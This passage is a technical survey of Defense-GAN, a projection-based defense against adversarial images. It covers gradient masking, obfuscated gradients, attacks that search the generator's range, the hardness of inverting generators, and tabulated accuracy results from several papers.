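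This weakness is harder to see on MNIST because a digit image contains little besides the strokes that determine its class, so a reconstruction with the wrong strokes usually has a large pixel error as well. The CelebA task has only two classes, and the broad features that the reconstruction keeps may be enough to classify most images correctly.

### How the generator's training affects the result

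The generators in these experiments differ in design, training and the images they have to reproduce. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) tested the effect of training time. They saved the networks at different stages of training, used them to clean FGSM images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and measured the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy generally rose with training, but unevenly, which they attribute to the instability of GAN training. Their variant of the search adds the discriminator's score to the objective.

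They also ran the ordinary Defense-GAN search for 5,000 steps against five attacks. BIM takes repeated small FGSM steps, much like PGD, and MIM adds momentum to them. VAM changes the image in the direction to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. Each cell shows accuracy on attacked images without a defense and then with Defense-GAN:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
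|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% → 74% | 11% → 43% | 30% → 42% | 34% → 67% |
| PGD | 2% → 74% | 7% → 48% | 6% → 47% | 13% → 58% |
| BIM | 2% → 12% | 7% → 11% | 20% → 38% | 16% → 49% |
| MIM | 3% → 32% | 8% → 27% | 21% → 35% | 15% → 44% |
| VAM | 32% → 34% | 50% → 32% | 45% → 45% | 67% → 70% |

On clean images, the undefended classifiers had accuracies of 97%, 89%, 78% and 87%. Under the VAM attack on Fashion-MNIST, the undefended classifier still labeled half of the images correctly. Defense-GAN's projection reduced that to a third, presumably because it damaged more images than it repaired.

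The 74% for FGSM on MNIST is far below the 92% that Samangouei and colleagues measured with their main settings. Santhanam and Grnarova trained their MNIST generator for only 2,000 steps, without tuning, and they describe a search that starts from a single random code. Either could account for much of the gap, and the attacks may also have differed in strength. The difference between PGD (74%) and BIM (12%) on MNIST is hard to attribute to the defense, because the two attacks work in nearly the same way. The most likely cause is a difference in their settings.

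Samangouei and colleagues warn in their conclusion that GANs remain challenging to train, and that Defense-GAN will do worse on both original and adversarial images if its GAN is poorly trained.

### How hard is the exact search?

More restarts make the search more likely to find the closest image but never guarantee that it will. For some generators, there may be no practical method that can guarantee it. Lei, Jalal and colleagues proved in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) that deciding whether a given image lies in the range of a four-layer generator is NP-complete when the generator uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A fast method that worked for every such generator would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

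Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a generator. The puzzle has a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let each entry of the latent code stand for one variable, with +1 for true and −1 for false. For the condition above, the generator has one unit that computes

ReLU(−z_a − z_b + z_c − 2)

If a and b are false and c is true, the condition fails, and the unit outputs 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. In every other case the sum is negative, so the unit outputs 0. The next layer counts the failed conditions by adding these outputs, so a code with G(z) = 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. To handle codes with arbitrary real entries, Lei and colleagues add layers that limit each entry to between −1 and 1, and a second output that reaches its required value only if every entry is exactly +1 or −1.

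Defense-GAN needs only a close image, not an exact match. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) showed that even deciding whether the range comes within a given ℓ2 distance of an image takes time exponential in the length of the code, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that conjecture in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the refutation does not make results that relied on the conjecture false, but it does remove their support.

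The weaker conclusion, that approximate inversion is NP-hard, should still hold because Duman Keles and Hegde built their ℓ2 argument on two NP-complete graph problems. Whether NP-hard problems have fast algorithms is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026 according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help a defender in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

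These are all worst-case results about generators built to be difficult. Lei and colleagues also proved that inversion is easy, with high probability, when the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. For an image exactly in the range, one can then recover the code by solving linear equations one layer at a time, starting from the output. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) extends provable inversion to weights that aren't random, but still requires the number of active units in each layer to exceed the full width of the layer before it. Defense-GAN's MNIST generator has trained weights and narrows sharply at the end, where 128 channels become a single image.

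Lei and colleagues compared gradient descent with their layer-by-layer method on random two-layer networks. Both always recovered short codes, but gradient descent failed completely once the code had 60 or more entries, while the layer-by-layer method kept succeeding up to 109. They then trained a small GAN on MNIST, with a code of 20 numbers, and added noise to its images. Gradient descent almost always missed the global minimum, even with up to 10,000 steps, whereas their method usually recovered the original code with good accuracy. Bora and colleagues had recovered generated digits almost perfectly with gradient descent, but they kept the best result from ten starts.

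A better search might therefore have made many of Defense-GAN's restarts on MNIST unnecessary. It would not have fixed the low accuracy on CIFAR-10, where gradient descent already had the lowest pixel error of the methods Lin and colleagues compared, but the classifier still mislabeled 56% of its reconstructions.

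## Why did the authors' own white-box attacks fail?

Samangouei and colleagues ran three white-box attacks on Defense-GAN, and three of their four MNIST classifiers stayed at least 98% accurate. They attributed this to the search, because an attacker who wants the gradient of the whole system has to work backwards through all L steps of gradient descent. But their white-box attacks did less damage than their black-box ones, even though a white-box attacker knows more, probably because the white-box attacks never obtained a usable gradient. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that the defended classifiers were robust.

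### The original results

In the black-box tests, FGSM noise with ε = 0.3 lowered the accuracy of undefended classifier A on MNIST from 99.7% to 54–63%, depending on the substitute network. With Defense-GAN, A scored 91–93%, and all four classifiers scored 88–94%.

The white-box tests used FGSM, RAND+FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. RAND+FGSM first shifts each pixel up or down by 0.05 at random, then takes an FGSM step of 0.25, so no pixel changes by more than 0.3. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no limit on the ℓ2 distance. The attacker also knew the random starting codes, though Samangouei and colleagues noticed little difference when these were withheld.

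Each cell below shows MNIST accuracy under attack, first without a defense and then with Defense-GAN (L = 200, R = 10, classifier trained on reconstructions):

| Classifier | Clean, undefended | FGSM | RAND+FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 21.7% → 98.8% | 17.9% → 98.8% | 14.1% → 98.9% |
| B | 96.2% | 2.2% → 95.6% | 1.7% → 94.4% | 3.2% → 91.6% |
| C | 99.6% | 33.1% → 98.9% | 10.3% → 98.5% | 12.6% → 98.9% |
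| D | 99.2% | 3.8% → 98.0% | 5.0% → 98.0% | 3.2% → 98.3% |

The results were weaker on the other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, classifiers A, C and D kept 86–90% accuracy under the two FGSM attacks, while B, which scored only 74.7% on clean images, kept 63–66%. On the CelebA faces, accuracy was 90–93% under the FGSM attacks but 75–82% under Carlini-Wagner.

Defense-GAN looked far better than the two defenses Samangouei and colleagues compared it with. Under the white-box attacks on MNIST, accuracy with MagNet was only 2–19%. Adversarial training on FGSM examples kept accuracy as high as 91% under the FGSM attacks, but only 1–28% under Carlini-Wagner. In the black-box tests, adversarial training did better than Defense-GAN for classifiers A and C (97–98% against 91–94%), but B's accuracy fell to 11–21%, worse than with no defense.

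The white-box comparison with MagNet is hard to interpret because gradients pass easily through MagNet's autoencoder. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, classifier A had 4% accuracy with MagNet and 99% with Defense-GAN. This gap may reflect how easily the attack could calculate gradients more than how many adversarial examples remained with each defense.

### The argument from cost

Samangouei and colleagues explain in an appendix why they expected gradient attacks to fail. The generator and the classifier together form an ordinary network, and gradients pass easily through both. The search is harder to differentiate because the final code z* depends on the image through L nested steps. Computing the derivative of z* requires applying the chain rule L times and handling large arrays of derivatives, which they call increasingly prohibitive as L grows.

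An attacker doesn't need to build those arrays. Backpropagation carries a single vector back through each step, which takes as much computation as a few passes through the generator. Memory use grows with L, but the attacker can reduce it by recalculating some steps. If one gradient takes four times as long as the defense, which needed 0.675 seconds per digit, an attack of 100 iterations would take four and a half minutes per image. Athalye and colleagues reject slowness as a protection in principle. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack isn't more robust than one that takes one second.

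Samangouei and colleagues also offered experimental evidence that a longer search protects the classifier. Under white-box FGSM, classifier A scored 98.8% with L = 200 search steps but only 94.7% with L = 25. They compared both scores with 99.7%, the accuracy of the undefended classifier on clean images. But a short search also lowers accuracy on clean digits, where classifier F scored 98.6% with 200 steps and 92.7% with 25. F and A are different networks, but the two pairs of scores are so similar that poor reconstruction could explain the whole difference between A's scores under attack.

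### The gradient through L steps

The gradient of the search follows from its update rule. One step changes the code to

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − 2η J(zₜ)ᵀ (G(zₜ) − x)

with the learning rate η and the generator's matrix of derivatives J as before. Let Dₜ = dzₜ/dx be the matrix that describes how the code after t steps responds to a small change in each pixel of the input. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

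Dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) Dₜ + 2η J(zₜ)ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the reconstruction error with respect to z. The first term carries forward the image's effect on earlier steps. The second is the image's direct effect on the current step. D₀ is zero because the starting code is random and doesn't depend on the image.

Every later step multiplies an early contribution by another factor I − ηH. If that factor is 0.9 in some direction, 200 steps shrink the contribution to 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size. If it is 1.05, they enlarge the contribution about 17,000 times. Factors above 1 occur where the error surface curves downwards, as on a hump between two valleys. The contribution also grows when the learning rate η is too high for a steep valley. If η times the curvature is 2.05, the factor is −1.05, and the search jumps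 back and forth across the valley in growing steps.

The parabola example from earlier, with G(z) = (z, z²) and x = (0.2, 2), has both shrinking and growing factors. These are the values for the search that starts at z = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.05. The last column is the derivative of the code with respect to the first coordinate of x:

| Step | Code before the step | Factor 1 − ηH | Derivative after the step |
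|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.15 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 1.05 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.805 | 0.91 | 0.287 |
| 4 | 0.962 | 0.74 | 0.314 |
| 6 | 1.179 | 0.47 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 1.255 | 0.35 | 0.157 |
| 15 | 1.257 | 0.35 | 0.154 |

The derivative overshoots while the search is still leaving the hump, then settles at the correct value, 0.154. By then the first steps contribute almost nothing to it. This does no harm, because once the search has reached the bottom of a valley, its starting point in that valley no longer matters, and the most recent steps supply the gradient.

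Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, say that the gradient through a long search is likely to vanish, as it does in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The comparison only partly fits, because Defense-GAN uses the image again at every step, whereas an input to a recurrent network enters once and its effect can fade completely after 200 steps. Vanishing contributions from early steps would therefore not be enough to destroy the gradient of a search that has converged.

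Clean accuracy kept rising as the number of search steps increased to 1,600, so Defense-GAN's search often hadn't converged after 200. An unfinished search may have spent many of its steps in regions where the factors exceed 1. Momentum complicates the recursion further by making each update depend on earlier ones.

An exploded gradient can still be mathematically correct, but only for extremely small changes. If the derivative is 17,000, changing one pixel by 0.0001 should move the code by 1.7, which may be far enough to reach another valley. Such a derivative is useless for choosing a change of 0.3. Restarts add another problem, because the defense keeps the best of R runs. A small change to the image can make it switch runs, and the derivative of the winning run does not account for that possibility.

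### The derivative of the projection itself

The attacker can avoid the search history altogether and ask how the closest generated image moves when the input moves. At the bottom of a valley, the slope of the reconstruction error is zero:

J(z*)ᵀ (G(z*) − x) = 0

If x changes slightly, z* has to move so that this equation still holds. Differentiating it with respect to x gives

(JᵀJ + S) dz*/dx − Jᵀ = 0

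and therefore

dz*/dx = (JᵀJ + S)⁻¹ Jᵀ

The matrix S, the residual curvature, is the sum over all pixels i of the remaining error Gᵢ(z*) − xᵢ times the matrix of second derivatives of Gᵢ. JᵀJ + S is half the Hessian of the squared error, and it has an inverse whenever that error curves upwards in every direction at z*. Under that condition, the implicit function theorem guarantees that z* changes smoothly with x for small enough changes in x.

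In the parabola example, JᵀJ is 7.32 and S is −0.84. The derivative of the code is (1, 2.51) divided by their sum, 6.48, which gives (0.154, 0.388). The first entry matches the value the recursion reached after 15 steps.

This agreement holds in general for a search that converges. Near the bottom of the valley, H and J hardly change, so the recursion adds up a geometric series:

(I + A + A² + …) 2η Jᵀ, with A = I − ηH

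If all the factors lie between −1 and 1, the series in brackets equals (ηH)⁻¹, and the total is 2H⁻¹Jᵀ, which is the formula above.

The derivative of the reconstruction with respect to the image is the matrix J dz*/dx. If the image lies exactly on the generator's range, S is zero and this matrix becomes J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, the orthogonal projection onto the range's tangent space at that point. It keeps only the part of a change that points along the range. An attacker who multiplies the classifier's gradient by this matrix learns which changes will survive the defense.

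Calculating the formula doesn't take much computation for a small generator. Chen and colleagues say that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a code of 128 numbers, so JᵀJ + S would be a 128 × 128 matrix. Filling it in requires a few hundred passes through the generator, fewer than the 2,000 the defense makes for every digit. Chen and colleagues still think inverting the matrix takes too much computation when the code is long and the attack takes many iterations.

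Chen and colleagues use a shortcut. Their attack runs the search to find z*, takes five steps of gradient ascent away from it and five steps of descent back, and differentiates only through the descent. They prove that this gives approximately the first few terms of the geometric series. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the step size. With a factor of 0.9, five steps recover only 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the derivative in that direction, whereas with the parabola's factor of 0.35 they recover more than 99%. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the largest learning rate that still brings the code back to z*. With these gradients, they produced adversarial examples against Defense-GAN in two-class tests, on the digits 3 and 5 and on photographs of planes and horses.

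So a useful gradient exists even when backpropagation through the full search fails to produce it. But this gradient describes only the area around the current local minimum, and it assumes that the search reaches that minimum. An attack that uses it can still fail if the defense stops early or a different restart produces the closest reconstruction.

### Obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking is the older term for any defense that lacks useful gradients, including networks that learn during training to make their gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for the special case in which a defense's design makes its gradients useless to an attacker. They distinguish three forms of obfuscated gradients.

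Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defense that causes them by turning each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the string unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Stochastic gradients come from randomized defenses, such as those that resize and pad each image at random. A gradient calculated for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense evaluates a network many times and feeds each result into the next evaluation.

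Athalye and colleagues put Defense-GAN in the last group, though it also has features of the others. Its starting codes are random, and its choice of the best restart can change abruptly.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven had obfuscated gradients. Like Samangouei and colleagues, some other inventors had dismissed the strongest attacks as impractical. PixelDefend's inventors thought differentiating through their whole procedure was too difficult, because the gradients would vanish and the attack would require a lot of computation. The inventors of random resizing and padding called an attack on many random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out both attacks successfully, using an approximate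 gradient for PixelDefend and an average over random patterns for the other defense.

### Warning signs in the published tables

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
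- A larger perturbation budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks.

The black-box sign is the clearest in Samangouei and colleagues' results. They ran FGSM with ε = 0.3 in both settings and used the same search. The table shows the accuracy of Defense-GAN, taking the more damaging of the two substitute networks in the black-box columns:

| Classifier | MNIST, black-box | MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box |
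|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.4% | 98.8% | 47.9% | 87.9% |
| B | 88.4% | 95.6% | 37.2% | 62.9% |
| C | 92.2% | 98.9% | 48.7% | 89.6% |
| D | 91.6% | 98.0% | 40.1% | 87.5% |

The black-box attack lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack in all eight comparisons, even with the less damaging substitute. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including train a substitute. Classifier C's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was therefore at most about 49%, even though its accuracy in the white-box test was 90%.

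Samangouei and colleagues describe the same pattern in adversarial training, which they say tends to protect better against white-box attacks than black-box ones. They attribute this to gradient masking, but they don't apply that explanation to Defense-GAN.

The results of the unlimited attack are another clear sign that the white-box attacks were applied incorrectly. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, and the classifier should then answer 7. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) therefore treats an unlimited attack that doesn't reach 100% success as incorrectly applied, and advises researchers to report the distance the attack needed instead of its success rate. Against Defense-GAN on MNIST, the unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack left classifiers A and C at 98.9% accuracy. Athalye and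 colleagues note that it caused only 30% errors even on the most vulnerable model, and conclude that unrolling the search "breaks gradients".

The attack's settings were partly to blame. Even without a defense, the attack left classifier A with 14.1% accuracy and C with 12.6% on MNIST, where an unlimited attack should have reached zero. Samangouei and colleagues ran it for 100 iterations with a learning rate of 10 and a fixed constant c = 100. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a learning rate of 10 can easily move a pixel from one end of the range to the other. Carlini and Wagner had designed the attack to search for a good c for each image, and Carlini recommends at least 1,000 iterations. Poor settings can't fully explain the failure, though, because the same attack still fooled most undefended classifiers most of the time.

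On MNIST, the one-step FGSM attack did as well as the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack, or very slightly better, against classifiers A, C and D, even though only FGSM had a limit on perturbation size. Carlini-Wagner was more effective against classifier B on MNIST and all four classifiers on CelebA. It may have received some useful gradient in those cases, or its perturbations may simply have been very large.

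The remaining two signs can't be checked from Samangouei and colleagues' tables, because they include no random sampling and every white-box FGSM test used a budget of 0.3. The researchers did vary the budget in black-box tests of classifier F with 400 steps, where the direction of the noise came from another network. In those tests, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 93.1% on MNIST and from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

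The choice of attacks was also weak. Two of the three were versions of FGSM, which Carlini says was never meant as a strong test of robustness and which many defenses withstand almost perfectly. Knowing the starting codes also made little difference, though it should have helped considerably if the attacks had used the path of each search. This suggests that the attacks gained little from the search.

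### What the attack code differentiated

In a "white-box" attack on a system like Defense-GAN, the attacker can differentiate through the search that projects the image onto the generator's range, as Samangouei and colleagues' discussion implies, or compute the attack on the classifier alone and apply the projection only afterwards. In the second case, the attacker knows the classifier's weights but ignores the defense.

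The instructions for the 2018 code have the user choose an attack, a defense and a classifier for each white-box run, but they don't specify where the gradient comes from. This is clearer in the code for the successor method by Lin and colleagues, which Samangouei and Chellappa helped to write. In its script *whitebox.py* (2019), credited to "The Inv-GAN Authors", the FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks target the bare classifier. The script generates the attacked images, then reconstructs them and classifies the reconstructions. Only the attacks based on BPDA, which uses a stand-in for the defense when calculating gradients, take the projection into account.

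The 2019 script therefore doesn't differentiate through the search in its ordinary attacks, so those attacks don't test whether unrolling works. The 2018 results, however, suggest that the 2018 experiments worked differently. FGSM noise calculated on the bare classifier should do about as much damage as same-sized noise from a substitute, or more, because the attacker has the real weights. But on Fashion-MNIST, classifiers A, C and D scored 29 to 47 points higher under white-box FGSM than under black-box FGSM. Even people find these images hard to classify under noise this large, yet the three classifiers still labeled about 88% of them correctly under the white-box attack.

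Very small gradients wouldn't explain the failure, because FGSM uses only the sign of each entry. A gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ changes a pixel by the full 0.3, just as a gradient of 1 would. But a gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so FGSM leaves that pixel unchanged. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a SecML-Torch programming tutorial, shows the same symptom with PGD, where accuracy barely changes under attack, and recommends checking the size of the gradient. If the gradients in the 2018 tests were zero for most pixels, the "attacked" images were nearly clean. The other possibility is that the signs were essentially random, so the attack added random noise, most of which projection removes.

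## Are there adversarial images inside the generator's range?

The range of an ordinary MNIST generator does contain adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues found one near every digit they attacked. A perfect projection would pass these images to the classifier unchanged, but they did not fool the real Defense-GAN because its search returned different images.

### Searching the range directly

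If P is a perfect projection, then P(G(z)) = G(z) for every latent code z, so the defended classifier gives G(z) the same label as the undefended one. An attacker who considers only generated images can therefore ignore the projection and optimize z instead of the pixels. Athalye and colleagues call this change of variables reparameterization. Their first attack, Evaluation A, solves

minimize over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

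The first term is the reconstruction error that Defense-GAN minimizes. The second term falls as the classifier's output moves towards a wrong label, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. The attacker first finds the reconstruction of the clean image x with an ordinary search, then starts the attack from that reconstruction.

The gradient of this objective is

J(z)ᵀ [2(G(z) − x) + c ∇ℓ(G(z))]

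where J(z) is again the generator's matrix of derivatives. Each step needs one pass forwards through the generator and the classifier and one pass back. The nested steps of the defense's search don't appear anywhere in the formula, so they can't make the gradient vanish or explode.

Athalye and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN and a classifier on MNIST, and the classifier had 99.3% accuracy on clean images. Their attack ran for 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, and it succeeded every time. The mean ℓ2 distance was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. They give the ratio as 1.46, presumably calculated before rounding. Over the whole image, the distance is about 2.1 with the defense and 1.45 without it.

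The attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, so the distance is more informative than the success rate. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 2.1 changes each pixel by about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the undefended classifier. Part of the 2.1 is representation error, which was present before the attack began.

The parabola G(z) = (z, z²) can contain adversarial images. As before, a point's true class is the sign of its first coordinate. Suppose the classifier has learned a slightly wrong boundary and labels a point "positive" only if its first coordinate is above 0.15. It labels the clean image G(0.2) = (0.2, 0.04) correctly. But G(0.14) = (0.14, 0.0196), which is only 0.063 away and also belongs to the positive class, gets the label "negative". Both points lie on the parabola, so a perfect projection would leave them unchanged.

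### What a perfect search would be worth

Adversarial examples inside the generator's range limit how much any projection can help. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) quantifies this limit in terms of r, the distance from a generated image x to the nearest generated image with a different label. It proves that, with a perfect projection, an attacker must change x by at least r/2 to change its label.

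The proof uses the earlier bound on how far a reconstruction can be from the clean image. Suppose the attacker submits x′ and the projection returns an image whose label differs from x's. With no representation or search error, that image is at most 2‖x′ − x‖ from x. But it must be at least r from x, so ‖x′ − x‖ is at least r/2.

The factor of two means that Evaluation A may not be the strongest attack on a perfect projection. If the attacker submits an image slightly past the halfway point between x and an on-range adversarial example, the projection may map it to that example. Even if no on-range adversarial example were closer to x than 2.1, the theorem would guarantee safety only for perturbations up to about 1.05, which is less than the 1.45 that fooled the undefended classifier.

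Fawzi and colleagues also measured both distances for generated house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the change that was enough to alter the label of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average image's ℓ2 norm:

| Dataset and classifier | Change within the range | Change in any direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, two-layer LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8 |
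| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |

An attacker confined to the range needed changes 2 to 30 times larger than an unconfined one, so a perfect projection could make attacks on photographs considerably harder. But the CIFAR-10 changes were still below 1% of the norm. On SVHN, the larger networks resisted ordinary changes better than LeNet did, but were no better against changes within the range. The measurements count every change of label, including any that were correct because the picture had changed class.

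### The real search missed them

When Athalye and colleagues gave their on-range images to the actual Defense-GAN, the attack failed. They write that the projection moves such an image "off the projection". The wording is confusing, because the search always returns a generated image, though a different one from the image it received. Jalal and colleagues explain that the search may find a latent code close to the attacker's without matching it.

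They report the same failure with faces. They looked for pairs of latent codes that produced almost identical images but received different labels from a gender classifier. Of the pairs they generated, 93% were within the distance limit, and the classifier gave different labels to 57% of those. After the images went through the complete defense, none of the pairs received different labels.

A small error in the search may be enough because Evaluation A minimizes distance. It has no reason to go much further than the classifier's boundary, so its images probably end up only just on the wrong side. The parabola shows the effect. Suppose that the defense starts its search at z = 0.5 and takes 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.05:

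| Submitted image | Distance from the clean image | Code after 20 steps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(0.14) | 0.063 | 0.166 | positive (correct) |
| G(0.05) | 0.155 | 0.090 | negative (wrong) |

The first image is adversarial, but the short search from 0.5 stops before it crosses the boundary at 0.15, which it would do at step 29. A search from −0.5 starts on the other side of the boundary, so it gives the wrong label however early it stops. The second image is further from the clean one, and even the short search from 0.5 gives it the wrong label.

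Athalye and colleagues found that Defense-GAN's search did not exactly rebuild images already in the generator's range, even with far more steps and restarts than the original used. Zhou, Liang and Chen, in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition*, argue that on-range attacks make Defense-GAN meaningless because the search will rebuild exactly the image it receives, but that is true only of a perfect search.

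### Does search error count as robustness?

Athalye and colleagues list Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy in their summary table and add in a footnote that the principle behind it has 0%. The 0% is for a classifier behind a perfect projection, under Evaluation A, while the 55% is what remained after a different attack, which used BPDA on the actual search. They therefore count Defense-GAN as only partly broken, unlike the other six defenses they attacked.

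The 55% can arguably be taken at face value. Robust accuracy is a property of the whole system as it runs, and an attacker has to fool that system, including its errors. If the errors reliably moved adversarial images back to the correct class, it wouldn't matter that they were unintended.

But the search ignores labels, so a miss can make the classification better or worse. The failure of Evaluation A is also weak evidence of safety, because Athalye and colleagues designed it for a perfect projection and then tried it on an imperfect one. An attacker who expects the search to miss can choose an image further inside the wrong region, as in the second row of the parabola table. Jalal and colleagues did something similar by averaging over random noise while they searched the range, and accuracy fell to 3%.

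Inaccurate projection kept the labels of adversarial images inside the generator's range correct, which leaves the defender with a tradeoff. A more exact search improves clean accuracy, as Samangouei and colleagues' measurements on MNIST showed, but it also reproduces these adversarial images more faithfully.

### Holes between the classes

Adversarial images exist inside the generator's range partly because the generator produces some pictures that belong to no class. Chen and colleagues examined the reconstructions that Defense-GAN's search returned for adversarial images that had fooled it. Many of the reconstructions were ambiguous shapes with no correct label. Chen and colleagues attribute these shapes to "holes" in the latent space, meaning codes for which the generator's output doesn't resemble the training data.

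Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why a single generator has latent codes that produce unrealistic images. Pictures of birds and pictures of cats probably form separate sets, with no path of realistic pictures between them. The latent codes form one connected region and the generator is continuous, so its range is also connected. A generator that produces both birds and cats must therefore also produce some images that are neither.

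Khayatkhoei and colleagues' simplest example has real data at only two values, −2 and +2, and a code z drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A continuous generator that produces both values must also produce every value in between. If it stays at −2 until z = −w and then rises in a straight line to +2 at z = w, a share w of random codes gives unrealistic values, and the slope of the line is 2/w. With w = 0.1, 10% of the outputs are unrealistic and the slope is 20. Reducing the share to 1% raises the slope to 200, and they note that stable training methods discourage such steep functions.

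More training can't remove the gap completely. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that a continuous generator with normally distributed codes produces images outside a disconnected dataset with positive probability, whatever the training algorithm. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) derives an upper limit on how precisely such a generator can match the data. Even if these images are rare, they remain a threat because an attacker searches for them instead of drawing codes at random.

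Chen and colleagues tried to keep the defense's search out of the holes. The generator had received codes whose entries came from a standard normal distribution, so they added a penalty to the reconstruction error:

‖G(z) − x‖² + β · MMD(z, u)

Here u is a sample of standard normal numbers, β is the weight of the penalty, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much two samples differ. The penalty treats the entries of z as a sample and grows when their distribution doesn't look normal. Even with this strong restriction, the search returned images unlike the training data.

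The two-value example suggests why, since the code z = 0 lies in the middle of the hole but is as typical as any other code. Testing whether z looks like a normal training code can catch extreme codes, but it can't detect a hole that the generator reached with ordinary codes during training.

Chen and colleagues found similar holes in Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a defense that has a separate variational autoencoder for each class and picks the class whose autoencoder rebuilds the image best. With codes of 32 numbers, the autoencoder for the digit 3 could also rebuild a 5. For pixels between −1 and 1, the mean ℓ2 distance needed to fool ABS was 3.90 with these codes and 4.85 with codes of eight numbers. Penalizing improbable codes again brought no significant gain. Chen and colleagues still judged both defenses about as protective as adversarial training.

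### Ordinary classification errors

Classifiers also mislabel generated images that look normal. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. If an attacker turns a 5 into a 6, the classifier's output of 6 is correct. Evaluation A limits the distance from the original digit but doesn't check whether the correct label has changed.

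Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, to keep the true class fixed, and then searched its latent codes for images that the classifier got wrong. They found such images for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, although these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Training the classifier on more images reduced both its test error and the success of these attacks, so they regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalization errors that an attacker finds by searching.

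They also tested projection on a synthetic set of letters whose true manifold they knew. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles, and projecting them back nearly always recovered the original image. However, they held the letter and font fixed during projection, which Defense-GAN can't do because it doesn't know the true class.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* tested a classifier using a generator with no flaws and almost unlimited training data. The task was to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself, and a program produced both the curves and their correct labels. After training on 66 million images, the classifier had 98.75% accuracy on clean images. Attacking the pixels with changes that were very hard to see reduced this to 12.9%. The most effective attack on the latent variables reduced it only to 94.8%, and people also found the images it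 misclassified ambiguous.

A range can therefore be nearly free of obvious mistakes, but this required far more training images than MNIST's 60,000. With about 33,000 images, the same kind of classifier was only 89% accurate even without an attack.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that if no class covers more than half of the generated images, then for any classifier at least 83% of random codes lie within a distance of 2 of a code with another label. This distance is modest, since a code of 100 normally distributed numbers has a typical length of about 10, and a smooth generator turns a modest change in the code into a modest change in the image. But the theorem applies equally to a classifier that is always right, so it doesn't prove that the range must contain images the classifier gets wrong.

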